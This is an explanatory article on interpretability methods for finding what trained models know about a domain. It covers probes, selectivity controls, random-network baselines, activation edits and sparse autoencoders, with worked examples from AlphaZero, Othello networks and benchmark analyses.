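# Reading what a trained model knows about a domain, and where that knowledge fails

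## What it means for a model to know a domain

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Some trained models continue a text word by word, while others choose chess moves, sort X-ray images or predict how a cell will respond to the loss of a gene. A model can do well in a domain, meaning a bounded subject with facts or rules to check the model against, even though nobody, including its developers, can list what it learned there or say where it will go wrong. Interpretability is the research field that looks for these answers inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the difficulty to the fact that developers design the training procedure, and so specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

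Saying that a model "knows" a domain is shorthand for saying that it covers the domain's concepts and cases. Concepts are properties of an input that matter in the domain, such as "the king is in check" in chess, and cases are individual inputs, such as chess positions. A model's coverage is the share of these concepts and cases that it represents and handles correctly. A gap is a part of the domain where coverage fails.

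### Activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. During training, the network computes an answer to an example, a formula measures how far the answer is from the desired one, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Large models repeat these steps a vast number of times. None of the steps explicitly involves domain concepts such as kings or diagnoses. If the finished network contains something that stands for "the king is in check", it arose because it helped reduce the error, directly or as a by-product.

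The calculation runs in stages called layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every position in the input (a word, say, or one move in a game record) carries a list of numbers, and each layer adds an update to that list:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the input, and the MLP term transforms the information at a single position. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations, which form one vector per layer and position. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for every input, so people examine them to find out what information a model has computed about a particular chess position.

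Reading such a vector one entry at a time, as if entry 417 meant "check" and entry 418 meant "castled", often fails because single entries (neurons) tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores many more concepts than its vectors have entries, so the concepts have to share entries. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis still to be proved for large language models.

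Researchers therefore look for directions. A vector of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction $\phi$ in that space is a set of weights, one for each entry. Multiplying the activations $h$ by these weights entry by entry and adding the products gives $\phi^\top h$, which measures how far $h$ lies along $\phi$. For example, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activations (2, −1, 3) give 3.6. If this number is high for positions with a check and low for the others, then check varies along $\phi$.

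Models represent some concepts as shapes other than a single direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. They argue that a claim about a direction makes sense only for a stated model, layer, concept and set of inputs. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows why. They took a small network that had learned the board game Othello from game records and looked for directions that separate black discs from white ones, but their readout was right only 62–75% of the time. When they relabelled the same discs "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so "mine" alternates between black and white, and no single direction matches colour on every move.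 Testing only for colour would have wrongly suggested that the network tracked the board poorly.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

All this takes a lot of work, and people usually test a model to find out what it can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and its main result is generally a single average.

An average score can hide a model's weakness in one subject. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. About 78% of the questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Someone who picks the top 50 models by overall score for STEM work misses roughly 22% of the models that a ranking on the STEM questions would have selected. The average is still informative, because ability on STEM questions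 and ability on the rest correlate at 0.965.

An average score also combines how many questions a model can answer with how reliably it answers them. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly however they are phrased and never answers the rest, while another can answer every question, but only under half of the possible wordings. Both score 50%. If each question is asked in five wordings, the first model gets all five right on 50% of the questions and the second on about 3% ($0.5^5$). Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured this in more than twenty models, using several checked paraphrases of each question. For the median model, the answer to 37% of the MMLU questions they used was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Of two versions of Meta's Llama model with nearly the same average, one got all five wordings right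 10 percentage points more often than the other, but got at least one right 9 points less often. Most pairs of similar models differed less.

The choice of questions also matters. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that at least 27% relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using questions that happened to be available. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. The review also found that 61% of the benchmarks target an ability made up of several others, and it recommends measuring each part separately.

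A model can answer a well-chosen question correctly without knowing the domain. It may have seen the question in training; Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a score. It may also rely on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs without following the domain's real structure. Two models with identical outputs on a test can run quite different calculations, and one of them may fail on unfamiliar cases. Exams written for people are especially risky because, according to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they are valid tests of a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways that people do. A model that misunderstands a concept in some other way can still pass the exam.

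### Three questions about a chess network

Suppose a network has learned chess from a large collection of games, and a researcher wants to know whether it has the concept "king in check". The researcher has to answer three separate questions: does the network represent the concept, does it use the concept, and on which inputs is the concept reliable? The network and all its numbers are invented.

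To test whether the network represents check, the researcher runs 10,000 positions through it, saves the activations from a middle layer and labels each position by the rules of chess. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations, to find a direction that separates positions with a check from the rest. Accuracy would be a misleading measure of the probe, because if 5% of the positions contain a check, a rule that always predicts "no check" is right 95% of the time. A common alternative is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two positions with a check score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without score 0.7 and 0.2. The position with a check scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing and the "no check" rule both get 0.5.

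Suppose the probe reaches 0.97. That score means little without a baseline, which is a simpler method or an untrained model that the result must beat. The input contains the whole board, and a network with random parameters passes much of it along, so a probe on an untrained copy might reach 0.90. Training would then account only for the increase from 0.90 to 0.97.

Baselines can also expose a faulty test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a case in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers showed models only one sentence of each pair, and the models could still predict many of the answers, so the popular datasets evidently permitted a shortcut. Later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use that shortcut.

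The same goes for a concept in the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Correlation also can't show whether the rest of the system reads a signal the right way round. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Their visual signals carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but they still reach to the wrong side. Similarly, a chess network could have a signal that is low when the king is in check, while its later layers treat low as safe. A probe trained on that signal would score just as well as if the later layers read it correctly.

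Testing whether a network uses a signal takes an intervention, in which the researcher changes activations during a run to see whether the output changes. An intervention meant to push the output toward a chosen result is called steering. To test the check direction, the researcher could take a position without a check, add the direction to the activations and let the later layers finish. If the network now favours king moves and blocks, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the check direction affects its play. If nothing changes, the network may not use the signal, or other parts of the network may have compensated for the disturbance, which Hu and colleagues report for language models after researchers disabled some of their attention components.

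A positive result would not prove that the direction represents check, because it might represent danger to the king in general, and adding it would then produce many of the same moves. Hu and colleagues advise stating in advance what a component does, and using that to predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. A true check signal should rule out every move that leaves the king attacked, even one that wins a queen, while a general danger signal would only make such moves less likely.

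If checks by knights were rare in the training games, the direction might instead track "an enemy queen, rook or bishop has a clear line to the king". In ordinary games the two coincide so often that the probe and the intervention both give excellent results. If knight checks make up 2% of all checks and the direction misses every one, the AUROC drops by only about 0.01. The network still has a gap, which an opponent who often uses knights will expose. It could do worse on composed chess problems, since many of their positions are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data.

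Physicists use the term "domain of validity" for the range of inputs on which a model is reliable. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler point out in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) that anyone who reads Newton's law of gravity can see where to distrust it, because the force it predicts grows without limit as the distance between two bodies goes to zero. A researcher can't see the limits of a network with millions of parameters by reading it, and has to find them by sorting cases into kinds, such as knight checks, and testing each kind separately.

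### The need for an outside standard

Every step of the chess example used labels from outside the network. The rules of chess determine whether a king is in check, so the researcher could label 10,000 positions without error. Few domains have such an exact standard. In medicine the standard may be a set of labelled scans or specialists' judgement, and in cell biology it may be a noisy experiment. Gambhir and colleagues hold that nobody can explain a model's scientific content without domain knowledge to compare it with. Their extreme case is a look-up table, which reproduces every example it contains but predicts nothing about any other, so a perfect fit to known data is not evidence of knowledge.

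The labels used to judge what a model knows can be wrong. Paquin and Jain repeated part of their analysis to account for an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's answer labels are mistaken. When a probe and the labels disagree on 5% of cases, someone has to check those cases before concluding that the model is wrong.

Knowledge that people lack is the hardest to check, because nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has. Models may well contain such concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, and they note that research has mostly kept to concepts people already understand. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that strongly affects a cell model's predictions but matches nothing in the textbooks. It could reflect an undiscovered regularity of cells or a quirk of how one laboratory prepared its samples.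 Studying the network more closely will not show which, because the network may have fitted its data through a different process from the one that produced them. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as initially a source of hypotheses about the domain, and confirming a hypothesis takes new data or an experiment.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that readings of activations could be used alongside benchmarks to test a model if the claims based on them are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if repeated runs identify the same mechanism and it still holds when the inputs change, and predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do on cases nobody has tried.

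Translation provides an example. A model translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine "el doctor", and a single neuron drives that choice. Suppose that every doctor in the training set is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to males, which would be harmless. Only sentences unlike those in the training set, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish the two readings, which is why prediction is required in addition to the other two standards. Similarly, telling whether a chess network represents "check" or "clear line to the king" takes a position with a knight, because a knight can give check without a clear line to the king.

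Lee, Liu and colleagues then rate four families of methods, and none passes on all three counts:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (networks that must compute through concepts chosen by experts) | Yes | Maybe | No |
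| Attention maps (pictures of which positions a transformer draws on) | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These judgements are inferred from earlier papers rather than tested in a common experiment, and the one-word entries leave out a good deal of variation within each family.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with some of the same authors, adds that methods that read or change a model's internals should beat the ordinary alternatives. In a comparison called AxBench, prompting (rewording the instructions) and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than these methods did. Someone who only wants to change what a model does may therefore not need its activations. For finding gaps in a model's knowledge, interpretability methods should beat a good set of test cases, sorted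 by kind.

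## Testing for a known concept with a probe

Researchers can use a probe to look for a concept in a model if they can name the concept and label inputs for it. Probing takes little compute and works on almost any network, but it finds only concepts that researchers think to look for. Extracting concepts that people do not yet have requires other methods, which later researchers tried on the chess program AlphaZero.

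### Training a probe

As in the earlier chess example, the researcher gives each input a label $y$, such as 1 for a position with a check and 0 for any other, and saves the activations $h$ from one layer. On part of the data, the researcher then fits a logistic regression, which turns activations into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ are the direction that the researcher is looking for, $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make this quantity as small as possible over the $N$ training examples:

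$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first part grows when the probe gives a true label a low probability. The optional second part is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most weights to zero. The probe then relies on only a few activations, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training examples. The model's own parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained. For a concept with a numerical value, such as the difference in material between the two players, the researcher leaves out $\sigma$ and minimises the squared error.

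The researcher scores the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it, and repeats the procedure at every layer and on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a probe can't detect a concept at layer 2 but detects it easily at layer 10, the layers in between made it readable.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied this procedure to a whole domain. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers probed only the network. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concept in the network's activations must have arisen from learning to play well.

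A concept in this study was any function that a computer could calculate from a position. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation adds up scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. The team wrote another 116, covering forks, pins, pawn structure and similar details. They computed every concept for positions from 100,000 human games. For numerical concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They fitted probes at all 20 of the network's layers, each with 16,384 activations, and at checkpoints across a million training steps.

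They scored numerical concepts by $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $c_m$ is the concept's true value in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of positive and negative cases and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect accuracy scored 1. The team plotted each concept's scores by layer and training step, and called this a what-when-where plot.

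Early in training, the probe could barely read Stockfish's total score from the network. The score became easier to read after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on, the probe's $R^2$ exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts started becoming easier to read at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run produced very similar plots. Threats of checkmate on the opponent's next move became steadily easier to detect from the first layer to the last, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead without help from the search.

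In well-trained networks, linear probes read some other concepts, including threats and the difference in piece counts, best at an early layer and less well at later ones. Someone who probed only the last layer would have missed them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such concepts as intermediate steps and then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

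The location of a calculation can also shift within the same network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a chess network that takes a playing strength as part of its input and imitates human players of that strength. Litman switched off attention components one at a time to see which mattered for a move. Raising the requested rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth of the calculation behind knight forks by 0.88 of a layer, out of eight, although no parameter changed.

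The AlphaZero probes did badly on several concepts, most of them about pawns. Even at the best layer and training step, they predicted poorly how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and they scored near zero on a few concepts at every layer and step. The low scores could reflect a gap in AlphaZero's knowledge, but McGrath and colleagues also suspect their own method. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe for a pawn concept may need many weights, which the penalty in the fitting formula discourages.

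A probe can also get a middling score because the model weighs the parts of a concept differently. Probes of AlphaZero predict Stockfish's overall threat score less accurately than they predict specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the queen. The overall score depends on the weight Stockfish gives each threat, and AlphaZero may detect the same threats but give them different weights.

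To look into such disagreements, the team examined the worst 0.05% of predictions from the probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions the probe predicted a better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for a queen that can be taken mid-exchange, because its search plays the exchange out before evaluating. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position mid-exchange, so it is useful for it to register that the queen can be taken. The errors came from a real difference between the two programs, which the team found only by looking at individual positions.

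### When a low score reflects the wrong question

The clearest case of a probe failing because its labels were wrong for the network comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of opposing discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares. On new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

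The team then tried to read the board from the activations, labelling each square black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

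Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the directions after all by using the "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels described earlier. Arithmetic explains why the relabelling worked. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let $t$ be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black when $m \times t = 1$. A linear probe can only add weighted activations, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product. The nonlinear probe could compute the product.

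This also explains why Nanda and colleagues' linear probe scored only 75% on the old black-or-white labels. About 47% of the squares are empty, and they could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the network's first attention step. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 74% of the time.

Some of the network's attention components draw only on one player's moves, which is further evidence for the new labels. A small network can also learn the representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a network with a single layer and a single attention component plays legal moves about 95% of the time, and that probes on that layer do about as well as probes on the first layer of the eight-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025)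 extended the work to seven other kinds of language model and also found evidence of a learned board. Finding out whether such networks have learned the rules of the game takes other tests.

A low probe score is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the researcher may have used the wrong labels, looked at the wrong layer, or chosen a probe that could not decode the format in which the model represents it.

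### When the probe does the work

The nonlinear Othello probe did part of the calculation itself, by combining "mine" with whose turn it was. That did no harm in this case, but a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn a concept that the network never computed. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest possible probe, so that any success can be credited to the network, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the network.

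Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the problem. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a text as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For their control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A language model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

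$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

For the chess network, a researcher could give every pawn formation in the data a random label, "yes" or "no", and make sure that the same formations occur in the training and test positions. Suppose a large probe gets 90% on the real question of whether the king is in check and 75% on the random labels, a selectivity of 15 points. A smaller probe gets 88% and 55%, a selectivity of 33 points. The smaller probe is slightly less accurate on the real question but gives better evidence, because its 55% on the random labels is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that it can hardly memorise anything.

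Barez and colleagues explain that low selectivity means only that nobody can tell whether the probe found the concept or exploited something else. The 15 points don't measure how much of the score comes from the network, because a probe that could memorise the real labels won't necessarily do so when they follow an easier pattern.

Hewitt and Liang's own results show how much this can matter. They used activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

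| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one but lost nearly all its selectivity. Dropout, a popular precaution that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

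A control task has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into a run without such reasoning. Activations from early steps worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a step was. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same step. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. In chess, if checks are more common late in the game, the researcher could shuffle the labels only among positions with the same move number.

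Random labels can also be too weak a control. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, where most concepts vary smoothly across space. Shuffling a concept's values across points destroys that smoothness, and every concept easily passed this test. The study instead compared its networks with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations.

A deeper objection comes from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which introduced a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe was 74% accurate on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The control task assumes that the activations cannot contain the random labels, but they do contain each word's identity, which is most of what a probe needs to learn a random tag. Selectivity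 is therefore useful for comparing probes of similar design on the same activations, but less so for comparing very different methods.

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, takes into account how many examples a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose a sender transmits the labels of 1,000 chess positions, half of them with a check, to a receiver who has only the activations. The first 100 labels take one bit each. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those 100, and every further label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the true label. (In practice they retrain the probes after each new batch.) If $p$ is 0.9 from then on, the other 900 labels take 137 bits, for a total description length of 237 bits. A probe that guesses at chance until it has 500 labels, and only then reaches 0.9, needs 576 bits,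 although both probes end up equally accurate. Memorising takes many examples, so it gives a long description, while a concept that the activations represent clearly gives a short one. McGrath and colleagues mention the method as a possible improvement on their own probes.

### When the input does the work

Even a small probe on a large network can succeed only because the answer is easy to read from the input. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on AlphaZero's input. The number of pieces each player has was easy to read from the input and from every layer, so reading it from layer 10 is no evidence of what the network learned.

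Each layer of a network is calculated from the one before, so it can lose information about the input but, in a strict sense, cannot add any. McGrath and colleagues compare this to a picture whose pixels have been reversibly scrambled, which contains the same information as the original but is far harder for people to understand. The layers can put information into a form that a simple model can use, and a probe measures how far they have done so.

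Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a scale. The floor is the best $R^2$ that anyone could reach from a few simple inputs, chosen in advance. The ceiling is the best $R^2$ that the full input allows. A probe's score then becomes a share of the distance between them:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tried this on small transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ, which its input does not state. The probe's target was the total weight of the evidence, and the floor was what the studies' stated error margins alone reveal about it. Garg then moved the network to data unlike its training data:

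| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe's $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share recovered ($U$) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The fall from 0.64 to 0.40 reflects the unfamiliar data, which contained less information about the target. The network recovered as large a share of that information as before, so the fall doesn't show that its representation breaks down out of distribution. However, the error in the network's estimates was 12 to 15 times as large.

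In this simulation Garg could calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly. With real data a researcher has to estimate both, and too low a ceiling makes the network look better than it is. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims from probing: that language models represent geography, the Othello board, the truth of statements and the demographics of their users. Some of these claims were still supported when the results were compared with a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

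### The dead salmon critique

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

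*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Applied to a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, many of its methods still return plausible explanations. The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how many of them match the real result:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of copies}}$$

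With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper tried the test on three probing tasks, two of them with BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they did not significantly beat the randomised copies at any layer. A randomised network still preserves much of the information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are often enough to classify it. Probes for parts of speech beat the copies only in the middle layers.

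The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents their names. The copies kept the trained vectors that represent words at the input, and only their later layers were random. The input vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to 0.38. The trained layers raised it slightly, enough to beat the copies clearly by the end of the network. The trained layers therefore improve the model's representation of location, but much of the location information was already in the input vectors.

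In response to the objection that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them, the paper argues that most improvements so far, such as limits on the power of probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers have added case by case. The paper partly agrees with people who judge an interpretation by whether it helps with a practical task, but points out that a practical benchmark without a baseline can be misleading in the same way. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

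The older game studies also partly answer the critique, because they already compared trained networks with untrained or barely trained ones. Li and colleagues' probes had an error rate of 26% on an untrained Othello network and 1.7% on the trained one. The AlphaZero plots start near the beginning of training, when a probe could barely recover Stockfish's total score. The critique applies most strongly to studies that compare a probe only with chance.

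A probe also doesn't always need to do better on a trained network than on an untrained one. That result would show that training made the concept easier to read. If the question is whether later layers have the concept available, it doesn't matter whether it came from training or from the input. The paper notes that the BERT layers that failed this test still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is present in the word vectors and survives even random layers.

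Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see a different weakness in most studies, which examine only a single finished model. They recommend studying how a behaviour develops during training and whether it recurs in other runs, because findings can change with the random numbers a model starts from. McGrath and colleagues did a little of both by examining checkpoints and a second run.

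### Testing whether the model uses the concept

All the controls so far test whether a model represents a concept. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation and cannot show that AlphaZero uses the concepts they found. They also tried to predict the network's estimate of who will win from human concepts. Material mattered most to the prediction early in training, and king safety and mobility became important much later, but these results are also correlational.

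A concept on the board often can't be changed without changing others. If a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, and its output may then make no sense.

The edit worked in Othello. Li and colleagues took a partial game and changed the network's activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They did this at a middle layer and at each layer after it, since the network would otherwise partly undo the change. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board has ten legal moves, the ten moves to which the network gives the highest probability should be exactly those, and each wrong inclusion or omission counts as an error. Measured against the new board's legal moves,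 the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06. These boards cannot have appeared in training, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

With the right labels, the edit became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the direction $w$ for "mine" from their linear probe and added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at every layer:

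$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

This turned an opposing disc into one of the player's own and left 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction, which removes a disc from the board, left 0.02. Another direction represents discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it lowered the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses that concept too, though the edit was less precise. For chess, Litman cites 2024 work by Adam Karvonen showing that a network trained only on lists of moves also represents the board and uses that representation.

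An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is "on" if either of them is on. When the input is on, switching off either component alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output on. A researcher who ran only this test could conclude that neither component matters. But forcing either one on when the input is off does change the output. Adding a concept where it is absent is therefore worth doing, as well as removing it where it is present.

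A successful edit can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that changing activations along a direction may work by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that their definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so their test can reject good explanations along with bad ones.

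A network that uses a concept may also rely on other things. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board first became readable with the layer at which the network's list of legal moves was first correct. If the network derives the moves from the board, the board should become readable first. From about the middle of the game, however, the moves were sometimes correct before the whole board was readable, and this happened more often as the board filled up. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on, so a simpler rule that does not need the whole board may be enough. Yet when the team edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with 0.11 errors on average. They suspect that the network runs more than one method side by side, although the edits alone would have given them no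 reason to look for a second one.

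## Listing what a model represents with a sparse autoencoder

McGrath and colleagues could probe AlphaZero for pins and forks because chess players already had names for them, but nobody could list in advance everything a model of human cells might have learned about thousands of genes. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, using only a model's activations. They get a list of directions, called features, which they name afterwards.

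### From activations to a list of features

The method assumes that the superposition hypothesis holds and that only a few of a network's many concepts apply to any one input. A chess position might contain a pin and a passed pawn but none of a hundred other patterns. If each concept has its own direction, an activation vector is roughly the sum of a few directions from a large set. An SAE tries to reconstruct that set, called the dictionary.

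Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied a common version, the TopK SAE, to two models of cells. Its encoder gives every feature a score:

$$f = W_{\text{enc}}(h - \mu) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector with $d$ numbers, $\mu$ is the average activation vector in the training data, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are adjustable parameters. Kendiukhov's dictionaries have $4d$ features, so $f$ is four times as long as $h$. The sparsity rule keeps the $k$ highest scores, 32 in this case, and sets the rest to zero. From what remains, the decoder rebuilds the activations:

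$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f_{\text{sparse}} + \mu$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. The decoder therefore multiplies 32 directions by their scores and adds them up. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Other SAEs set no fixed limit on the number of active features. They set negative scores to zero and add $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ to the loss, which keeps most features at zero, much as the penalty on a probe's weights keeps most of them at zero.

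The sparsity rule affects which features an SAE lists. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly from three units of the first direction and four of the second, or from five units of the third. An SAE limited to one feature must use (0.6, 0.8). This describes the activations with the fewest features, but the network's later layers may still process the two numbers separately.

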